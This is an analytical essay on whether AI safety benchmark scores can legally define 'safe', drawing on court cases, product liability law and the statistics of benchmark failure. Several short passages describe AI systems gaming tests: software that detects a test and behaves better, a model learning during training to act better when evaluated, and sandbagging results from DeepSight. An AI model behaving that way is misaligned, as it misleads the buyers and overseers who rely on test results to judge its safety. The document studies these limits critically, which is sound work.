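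Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* warned before the law took effect that 98 percent could still mean many misidentifications. It gave the example of Florida, where an error rate of only 0.1 percent could wrongly expose eight people a month to criminal investigation. The warning was sound, but the problem is larger than the article suggests, because the 98 percent figure does not limit that kind of error.

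#### No results to check

The legislature had asked for evidence that would have helped show whether the 98 percent threshold worked. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), due by November 2025, was supposed to analyse how police had used the technology, including how accurately it identified people from different groups. It had nothing to analyse because no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024.

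The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police forces and received 154 usable answers. Of these, 151 said they had not used face recognition and three said they had. Two of the three had withheld their data to protect ongoing investigations, and the third didn't know it had to report. Lack of money was the most common reason for not considering the technology. The report made no recommendations and didn't show whether algorithms that passed the test identified suspects accurately in Virginia.

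The report shows how easily a score can stop applying to a product. The state police had a face recognition system until March 2024, although they reported no use of it. Its supplier updated the algorithm automatically during routine maintenance, and the version listed in the annual reports changed. NIST's score applies to only one version. The 2025 directive addressed this by instructing police to confirm with the vendor that their algorithm was the one that had met the threshold.

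#### When the test changes its name

In 2023 NIST split the Face Recognition Vendor Test in two, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. Tests of whether two faces match became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and tests of other kinds of image analysis went into a separate programme. Virginia's law still required an evaluation "as part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test". On a narrow reading, no algorithm that NIST first tested after the change could qualify.

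Few judges would accept that result. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, existing procedures for taking part did not change, so the test was the same under a different name. For the annual check, the law also referred more loosely to assessments "offered by NIST". The state's 2025 directive kept using the old name. A change in the test's content would be harder to resolve. If NIST replaced its photos with more difficult ones, an algorithm's score could fall from 98.5 to 96 percent without the algorithm getting any worse, and the state would have to decide whether the legislature had meant the old photos or the new.

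The rule lapsed before any reported court decision addressed these questions. For campus police, the updated *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* in the Code of Virginia replaced it with a ban on buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. The new text does not mention NIST or 98 percent.

### A wind farm built to a faulty standard

Courts have decided comparable disputes about other products. In 2006 the Danish contractor MT Højgaard agreed to design and install the foundations of 60 wind turbines at Robin Rigg, off the Scottish coast, for the energy company E.ON. The contract required MT Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard for offshore turbines. It also specified a result: the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

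One value in a J101 equation was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who used the equation greatly overestimated how well the grout would hold the turbine towers to their foundations. MT Højgaard's designer followed the standard, and the connections began to slip soon after the work was complete. Repairs cost about €26 million. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent but had broken its promise about the result.

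The Court of Appeal read the contract more narrowly. According to Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose*, the court reasoned that people in the industry expected contractors to comply with J101 and generally knew that compliance did not guarantee 20 years of operation. The court considered the sentence about 20 years, buried in a technical schedule, too weak a basis for such a heavy liability.

In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's result. Under the decision, a contractor that promises both to follow a specification and to achieve a result normally has to do both. If one requirement is stricter, it prevails, and the other is a minimum. The contract supported this reading, since it described its technical requirements as minimum ones and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the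 design had to exceed them. Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, explained that courts generally expect a contractor to bear the risk if it agrees to a design that cannot deliver what it promised.

According to CMS's *MT Højgaard*, J101 also aimed for a service life of 20 years, with a failure rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The standard and the promise were meant to produce the same result, and the dispute arose only because the standard was wrong. The same could happen with an AI test whose automatic grader misses a class of harmful answers.

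If a contract contained two separate promises, "The assistant shall be safe" and "The assistant shall score at least 90 percent on Test T", the buyer would be in E.ON's position and the supplier would owe both. In the sample clause, however, the second sentence defines "safe", so the supplier can say that it made only one promise and kept it. Even with two promises, the buyer would have to prove what "safe" means, whereas E.ON had a result that a court could measure, a lifetime of 20 years.

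### Software that recognised the test

In the Volkswagen case, the test worked as written, but the car's software could detect it. Carmakers in the European Union had to show in a laboratory that a new model met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Diesel engines can reduce these gases by recirculating some of their exhaust, but this clogs the engine over time. *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (CJEU)* describes Volkswagen software with two settings, Mode 1 for laboratory approval tests and Mode 0 for the road. French investigators found that the software cut nitrogen oxides by almost 50 percent during approval, according to Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal*.

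On a narrow reading, the cars complied, because they had passed the prescribed test. But EU Regulation 715/2007 already prohibited "defeat devices", which it defined as design features that sense conditions such as speed or temperature in order to adjust the emission controls, and that make those controls less effective in normal use. It made an exception for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident.

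The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2020, in case C-693/18, on questions from a French investigating judge. It interpreted the prohibition broadly and the exception narrowly:

- Emission controls include systems that prevent the gases from forming, as well as those that clean the exhaust afterwards. The software could not escape the ban because it worked inside the engine.
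- Software that detects an approval test and improves the emission controls for its duration is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road.
- Preventing the engine from ageing or clogging does not justify such a device, as Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains. The exception covers sudden and exceptional damage.

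The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the same definitions in a related order, C-690/18. The ruling refers to the manufacturer only as company X, but Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Loses Top EU Court Case in Diesel Scandal* identifies it as Volkswagen, which had admitted fitting the software to millions of cars.

This is the strongest of the rulings for anyone who wants to stop the gaming of tests, but it depended on a prohibition that the legislature had already written, and the sample clause contains none. If the supplier's engineers programmed the assistant to recognise Test T and behave better, the buyer would probably have to rely on general rules against fraud or bad faith, which differ between countries. A model that learned during training to behave better when tested would be a harder case, even under a copy of the EU rule. The regulation refers to a design feature that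 senses something "for the purpose of" adjusting the controls, and the engineers may have had no such purpose. The EU also changed the test itself by adding on-road measurements.

### Building stone and the presumption of conformity

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder bought crushed stone to lay under a youth centre in Dublin. After the building was finished, cracks appeared in its floors and ceilings because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. The builder repaired the damage and sued the supplier under an old Irish statute that treats a sale as including a promise that the goods are of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose.

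A harmonised European standard covered stone of this kind. Under the EU's construction products law, a product that complied with the standard was presumed fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether this presumption bound a judge deciding whether the stone was merchantable. The Court of Justice answered that it did not. The presumption was meant to let products circulate freely between member states, and it did not determine what a seller owed a buyer under national contract law. The standard also did not govern how a party had to prove a breach of contract.

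The Court also decided that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the *Official Journal* publishes a reference to it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret such a standard. If a harmonised AI standard required a score on "relevant" test data, the Court could have the final say on what "relevant" meant, and companies in all member states would have to follow its answer.

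By analogy, the presumption of conformity under the AI Act would probably help a provider sell its system in the EU, but it probably wouldn't defeat a customer's claim that the system was unfit for its purpose. The analogy is imperfect because the construction law and the AI Act use different wording, but a supplier would still be unwise to assume that a certificate that satisfies the regulator also protects it against such a claim.

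### People who never signed the contract

A definition in a contract normally binds only the parties to it. If the assistant gives a hospital patient a dangerous dose, she can sue for her injury, and the two companies' agreement to call the assistant safe makes little difference to her claim. Her claim depends on how product liability law treats a test score.

In the United States, compliance with a safety regulation usually counts as evidence for the manufacturer but is not a complete defence, because regulators set minimum requirements and can be slow to notice new dangers. Under section 4 of the American Law Institute's influential restatement of product liability law (1998), a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while a jury may take compliance into account and still find the product defective. A voluntary test score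 carries less weight, since no public authority has decided that it is enough.

Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard that governed the risk in question. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. A score on a voluntary AI benchmark would not create this presumption, because the benchmark is not a mandatory federal standard.

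The main exception is pre-emption, under which federal law displaces conflicting state law, including claims for damages. Two Supreme Court cases on medical devices show when it applies. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Food and Drug Administration had allowed a pacemaker onto the market as substantially equivalent to an older device. Such reviews averaged 20 hours and compared the device with its predecessor without establishing that either was safe, and the Court allowed the patient to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter that burst during an operation had gone through the agency's full approval process, which averaged 1,200 hours and examined safety and effectiveness. Federal law therefore barred the patient's claims that the catheter's design should have been safer.

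The EU code of practice's comparison with a "safe reference model" resembles the review in *Lohr*, since the question is whether a new model is riskier than an old one. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 looks like an even weaker basis for pre-emption, because it imposes no safety requirement that a state claim could conflict with. An AI developer would have a much better argument for pre-emption if Congress required federal approval of a model's safety and prohibited states from adding to that requirement.

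The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, safety requirements, and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. This is close to the broad reading, because whether a product is defective depends on its safety, and compliance with a test is only one factor.

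The directive also favours the claimant. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, but a product that complied gets no matching presumption in its favour. A manufacturer has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, as might happen if a law obliged an assistant to answer a question it would otherwise have refused. Having passed a test is not enough for this defence. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability through a contract term, so a private definition of "safe" would not protect it against the patient's claim.

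The directive doesn't help the buyer that lost $40,000. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The buyer would still have to argue over the two sentences in its contract.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a passing score on an AI safety benchmark makes a system safe, either under a contract or in a product liability case. American courts are still deciding the earlier question of when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims over her son's suicide to proceed where they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not depend on a test score.

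## How much does a passing score prove?

When a court treats a passing score as evidence of safety, it still has to decide how much that evidence is worth. Suppose the assistant scored 93 percent on 1,000 questions from Test T, and nobody trained it on the questions or reported only the best of several runs. The score describes 1,000 answers. It takes three inferences to get from there to an assistant that is unlikely to do serious harm:

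| Inference | Claim it leads to | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the true rate | About 93 percent of the assistant's answers to all questions like those in Test T contain none of the listed harms | Enough questions, fairly drawn, and a grader that recognises harmful answers |
| From the true rate to behaviour in use | The assistant does about as well with the buyer's staff and customers | Test questions that resemble real ones, and checks on real conversations |
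| From behaviour to harm | Few people get hurt, and none badly | Knowledge of how serious each failure is and what people do with bad answers |

Psychologists faced the same problem when they began testing for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," a line that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes.

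Cronbach and Meehl proposed describing an abstract trait with a "nomological network", a map of how it should relate to other traits and to things people can observe. A network for the safety of assistants might predict that a safe one keeps refusing a dangerous request when the user rephrases it, gives correct doses and attracts few complaints. If assistants with high scores on Test T did all this and those with low scores didn't, that would be good reason to think the test measures safety. Salaudeen and colleagues consider such networks vital but still missing for AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also favours the approach, but concedes that building the network is the main difficulty.

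Samuel Messick, a later theorist of testing, also held that people validate the inferences they draw from a score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the six kinds of evidence he looked for. They concern a test's content, its theoretical basis, the structure of its scores, whether its results hold in other settings, whether they predict outcomes outside the test, and the consequences of using them.

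Salaudeen and colleagues use a similar list, but which evidence matters most depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about how a system will answer similar questions, the test mainly needs to cover the subject. If it is about something else that people can count, such as complaints per month, someone needs to show that scores predict that count. A buyer who mostly cares about complaints therefore doesn't have to settle what "safe" means, as long as someone has compared scores with complaints.

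### What 1,000 questions can show

Each score is partly luck, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different result. If the questions are independent, the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of questions and p is the assistant's true rate of harmless answers. For an assistant with a true rate of 89 percent, that is √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 10 answers. It gets 890 right on average, so the 900 it needs is only one standard deviation away.

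| True rate of harmless answers | Chance of scoring at least 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 88 percent | About 3 percent |
| 89 percent | About 17 percent |
| 90 percent | About 53 percent |
| 91 percent | About 88 percent |
| 92 percent | About 99 percent |

The test quite reliably separates an assistant with a true rate of 88 percent from one with a true rate of 92 percent, but an assistant near the threshold has about an even chance of passing. A buyer could raise the pass mark to about 916 correct answers, which an assistant with a true rate of 90 percent would reach only 5 percent of the time. The supplier would object that an assistant with a true rate of 91 percent would then fail nearly three times in four. More questions would reduce both errors but make the test more expensive.

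The Chinese standard for generative AI has the same threshold and minimum sample, so the table applies to it too. Its refusal test uses a smaller sample of 300 questions. A model that refuses 94 percent of the questions it should refuse has more than a one in four chance of reaching 95 percent on that test.

These figures depend on the questions being independent. If Test T has 100 scenarios, each in ten wordings, and the assistant responds the same way to all ten, the test has only 100 independent questions. An assistant with a true rate of 89 percent would then pass about 45 percent of the time.

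Even a perfect score only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If an assistant fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence, roughly 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 such questions a day would give about 30 harmful answers.

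To show that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. Safety benchmarks are far smaller. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists the sizes of several in use, from 100 items in SimpleSafety to 11,435 in SafetyBench. Even a perfect score on SafetyBench would only rule out failure rates above roughly one in 3,800. Testers can find rare failures faster by asking questions they expect to cause them, but the failure rate on those questions doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

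### Errors in the test itself

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. If it misses one harmful answer in five, an assistant that gives harmful answers 12 percent of the time will appear to give them 9.6 percent of the time. It will usually pass if the test is large enough, and adding questions makes this wrong result more likely.

Developers commonly use another AI model as the grader, and such graders disagree. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) compared how GPT-4o and a large Llama model graded the same answers from 16 small language models. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, one grader labelled the answer safe and the other labelled it harmful in 11 percent of cases, which is more than the 10 percent of harmful answers the sample clause allows. The disagreements went both ways and largely cancelled out over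 the whole set, but they might not for a single assistant.

In the main study, Shaik and colleagues tested 26 models on five benchmark suites, for a total of 741,312 evaluations. The models had between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. One suite measured bias with multiple-choice questions. On the other four, each answer received a final score of 1 for safe, 0 for harmful or 0.5 for ambiguous.

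In the comparison of judges, GPT-4o gave ambiguous scores to 55 percent of answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. These scores were more common for complex requests and for answers that were hard to follow or off topic. Many of them therefore reflected a model's inability to answer intelligibly, which is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more capable.

How much this matters depends on how one counts. Take an invented model that safely refuses 30 percent of requests, gives harmful answers to 20 percent and produces gibberish for the other 50 percent:

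| Treatment of gibberish | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts as safe | 80 percent |
| Left out | 60 percent |
| Counts as half safe | 55 percent |
| Counts as harmful | 30 percent |

Shaik and colleagues tried choices like these on the real results. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as judge, a model's rank varied on average by more than seven places out of 16. On Simple Safety Tests, where only 6 percent of answers were ambiguous, it varied by less than one place. They recommend publishing the share of ambiguous answers alongside the score. The sample clause implicitly counts gibberish as safe, since gibberish contains none of the listed harms.

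The study is limited because no human experts reviewed the ambiguous answers, and the researchers had to choose their own cut-offs to fit one suite into the three-way scale. On AirBench, another of the suites, ambiguity was much lower for models with at least 7 billion parameters, so the problem is probably less serious for the assistants most companies buy than for small models that run on a device.

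A test can mark correct answers wrong even when it has an answer key. In 2026 OpenAI audited two well-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Verified has 500 programming problems and uses automatic checks to decide whether a model has solved them. The audit of Verified, released in February, examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

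A safety test could have the same kind of fault as these benchmarks, which don't measure safety. For instance, its grader might count a helpful description of overdose symptoms as harmful. A supplier that had promised a score of 90 percent might then be unable to reach that score with any assistant useful to a hospital.

### From test questions to real users

Even an exact measurement of the true rate on Test T applies only to Test T's questions. If these are meant to provoke harmful answers, 93 percent probably understates how often the system responds safely to accountants who ask about invoices. It may be far too optimistic for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 7 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one.

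Salaudeen and colleagues suggest stress tests and comparisons across groups and conditions as evidence for this step. The buyer could, for example, run the assistant for a month and have people grade a random sample of its conversations. If the rate in that sample differed greatly from the score on Test T, the buyer would know not to rely on the test alone.

Benchmark designers often provide little of this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keywords and a language model narrowed these down, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They found that:

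- 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" was one example of a concept without an agreed definition.
- Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 17.1 percent drew at least some of their questions at random, which is what the arithmetic above assumes.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
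- 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Sometimes this was only the designers' suggestion that their approach captured users' intentions better.

These percentages describe benchmarks for language models in general, and only 8.1 percent of the sample concerned alignment. The review excluded tests that companies released without peer review, such as the internal ones in xAI's model cards. It also depended on judgement, and when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a drafter can't assume that anyone has shown what a benchmark's score means just because the benchmark comes from a respected conference.

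McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, asked how likely a benchmark is to mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, such as whether to deploy a model. They examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and starts from the assumption that it will happen. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce a failure's severity or likelihood.

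For example, McGregor and colleagues assign a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts this, and the researchers estimate that the restriction makes the failure 70 percent less likely. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate gets about 0.6 points for the reduction.

The benchmarks' average scores ranged from 13 to 74 out of 100, with a median of 40. AILuminate had the highest average, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against a task definition too broad for the test to cover properly, which is a particular danger when testing something as general as safety.

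BenchRisk relies on expert estimates of severity and likelihood, and when five people independently scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. At least one BenchRisk researcher had also worked on AILuminate. A high score means a benchmark's designers have taken many precautions. That is a reason to trust AILuminate's grades more than those of most benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the grades predict harm.

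Writing down what the test measures is an easy precaution. For Test T, the statement might read "how often a single written answer to a provocative question contains one of the listed harms". NIST recommends this step to evaluators in AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It issued the guidance as a draft for comment in early 2026, so a contract that refers to it should identify the version.

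### Safety or general ability?

A safety score can rise simply because a model has become better at everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned that developers could present such gains as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They reported the match as a correlation, where 100 percent would mean an identical order and zero would mean no relationship.

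Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For MT-Bench, in which a language model judges conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1 percent. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test. But few drafters would use either benchmark to define "safe", since both mostly reward answers that people like.

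A strong correlation doesn't make a safety test worthless. An assistant that knows more medicine will probably give fewer wrong doses, which makes it safer. But the same knowledge could help a poisoner, and a test of doses won't measure that. Ren and colleagues acknowledge both effects. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another. But tests of refusal and over-refusal captured a trade-off that general ability doesn't explain, because models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones.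 This supports the Chinese standard's use of separate question banks for refusal and over-refusal.

The clearest problem concerned BBQ, a bias benchmark that also appeared in the study of small models. One of its questions says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A rule that required a high BBQ score could therefore become easier to meet each year as models reason better, without any reduction in bias.

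Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. Correlations among bias tests, and among refusal tests, were frequently close to zero or negative. This may be because "bias" covers several different things, in which case each test could be sound. Either way, a contract that required "a recognised bias test" would let the supplier choose between tests that rank models differently. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, but the study used only single exchanges in English or other Latin-script text.

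The relationship between capability and safety may also be weakening for agents, systems that take actions for their users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that more capable models tended to behave better in a group of 21, with a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour. In 19 newer models the correlation was 0.07. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the samples are too small to establish a change. Models of similar ability also had very different safety scores, such as 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3, so the tests must measure something besides capability.

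### From bad answers to harm

Suppose the assistant behaves in use exactly as it did in the test. The buyer still doesn't know how much harm to expect, because an average treats all failures alike. The expected damage from an answer is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does, added up over all kinds. Two invented failures show how far this can diverge from the score:

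| Failure | Probability per answer | Damage each time | Expected damage per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 7 percent | $1 | $0.07 |
| Fatal advice about a dose | One in a million | $10 million | $10 |

The fatal advice accounts for more than 99 percent of the expected damage, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that it won't appear in a test of 1,000 questions. If the supplier eliminated the insults, the score would rise from 93 to 100 percent, but the expected damage would hardly change.

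Giving serious failures more weight helps only if the test has enough questions that could reveal them. Separate thresholds for each kind of harm would at least prevent a model from making up for bad medical advice with good manners. *DeepSight* (2026), which evaluated 14 models for severe risks, illustrates the need for them. No model came first on more than two of the measures, and some models with high overall scores did badly on particular ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, but one of the worst for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. (Some dangers don't appear in the tests at all, and no weighting can bring them in.)

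The damage also depends on what people do with an answer. A wrong dose harms nobody if a nurse always checks it against the chart, but it may kill a patient at home. A poison recipe adds little danger if the user already had a better one. Researchers can't measure these effects from the answers alone, so they have to study how people use them. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the assistant and compare their medication errors with those of the other wards.

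The choice of outcome matters in such trials too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier. A hospital that measured how quickly nurses finished their paperwork might report a success while medication errors rose. Like benchmarks, trials can also be too small to detect rare harms. One with a few thousand patients could detect a large increase in common errors, but it would almost certainly miss a fatal mistake that happens once in a million answers. For harms that rare, the buyer has to rely on incident records after release, which help only if somebody can trace an injury to the answer that caused it.

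## Which dangers do the named tests leave out?

The assistant that sent $40,000 to a fraudster had passed Test T, which scores only written answers. A larger sample or a better grader would not have revealed the problem. A named evaluation can have four kinds of coverage gap:

| Coverage gap | How it could arise under Test T |
|---|---|
| A risk is missing from the list | The listed harms include insults and poison recipes, but not help with hacking |
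| The test covers a listed risk with too few or too easy questions | Only three of the 1,000 questions concern drug doses, and every model on the market gets them right |
| The test covers the model, but the danger lies in the whole system | The model writes harmless answers, but the buyer has connected it to a bank account and a mailbox that strangers can write to |
| The model or its use changes after the test | The supplier replaces the model, or the buyer moves the assistant from the accounts department to a hospital ward |

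Adding more questions about doses would improve a test that has only three, but it would not show what the assistant does with a bank account.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field with a scoping review of 210 benchmarks. They included any benchmark that served to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so the 210 include tests of bias and toxic language as well as dangerous requests. They coded each one by hand for the risks it could detect, how it measured them, and how it connected those measurements to the world outside the test.

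To classify the risks, they used a grid that takes its name from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous:

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Confirmed risks, which the benchmark tests with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers overlook | 5 |
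| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

The first row makes up 81 percent of the total. That is partly excusable, because a legal threshold needs a fixed set of questions, or at least a fixed method for producing them, if two testers are to get similar results, and a fixed set can only test for dangers its writers thought of. Programs that keep altering a harmful request until a model answers it can find new failures, but they are harder to write into a contract. Still, a drafter who defines "safe" by a typical benchmark limits the word to dangers that somebody has already described.

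Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79 percent) measure safety mainly or only as a pass rate. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those justify the distinction with research, industry standards or usage policies. They call their counts indicative because hand coding involves judgement.

Their ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Coverage:** state what a benchmark leaves out, search for failures beyond fixed prompts, and treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems.
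- **Risk:** relate failure rates to how often people make such requests, justify severity scales, and report uncertainty, if possible with a safety margin.
- **Measurement:** define each harm and whose values decide it, record exact versions, draw on real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the communities it affects.

Stating the omissions is probably the cheapest of these, yet only 72 of the benchmarks documented blind spots.

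Results for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, show why the frequency of requests matters. The model failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 15.2 percent of those for sexual content, about seven times the rate. Requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that the model would answer requests for sexual content about 800 times as often as requests about self-harm. (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) This estimate doesn't account for severity, and one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than 800 sexual stories.

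### Popular benchmarks and Europe's four risks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover the EU's Code of Practice. They searched five large developers' public documents for the benchmarks the companies used, excluded those for coding and mathematics, and chose five of the rest. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts, which brought the total to six benchmarks and 194,955 questions.

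The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. The researchers used 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and nine tendencies, such as discriminating against people. Experts labelled each question in a sample of 597 with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. A question could have several labels. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the full set.

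| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
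| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then grouped these labels under the Code's four named risks. The grouping is their own, because the Code doesn't link the two lists. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8 percent to cyberattacks and 0.4 percent to loss of control.

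The high figure for manipulation is misleading, because nearly all of those questions test for factual errors or bias. Only the 642 in the table, about a third of one percent, directly concern manipulating people. The low figures also overstate coverage. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of these ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being switched off.

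Using Gemini to classify the questions adds some uncertainty. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect. But if only 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about how well Gemini recognises such questions. It may have missed some, but only thousands of misses would change the overall result. It also applied some labels to questions that didn't fit them. For instance, it labelled thousands of text-only questions as tests of handling images or sound because they described things like diagrams in words.

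The choice of benchmarks matters more. Nobody designed a general-knowledge exam to test whether a model can copy itself, so a count of zero is unsurprising. Developers have separate tests for hacking and weapons, and outside organisations run some of them. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such tests are not part of a standard public set. Their study therefore gives good reason not to name the most popular benchmarks in a safety rule, but it is weak evidence that nobody tests for the missing risks.

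A newer mapping supports that reading. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for public benchmarks that addressed the four risks. They assembled 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, but they describe the coverage as uneven and warn against using the results to certify a model as safe.

Readers may miss such warnings. In a survey of 21 volunteers who had explored the researchers' online dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and the survey measured only how well people thought they understood.

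### China's list and Europe's list

Some omissions are deliberate. The 31 risks in China's standard and the four that the Code names overlap very little:

| Danger | China's 31 risks | The Code's four named risks |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | No entry of its own, but may fall under national security, terrorism or illegal content | Listed |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | No entry of its own, but may fall under national security or illegal content | Listed |
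| Loss of human control over the model | Absent | Listed |
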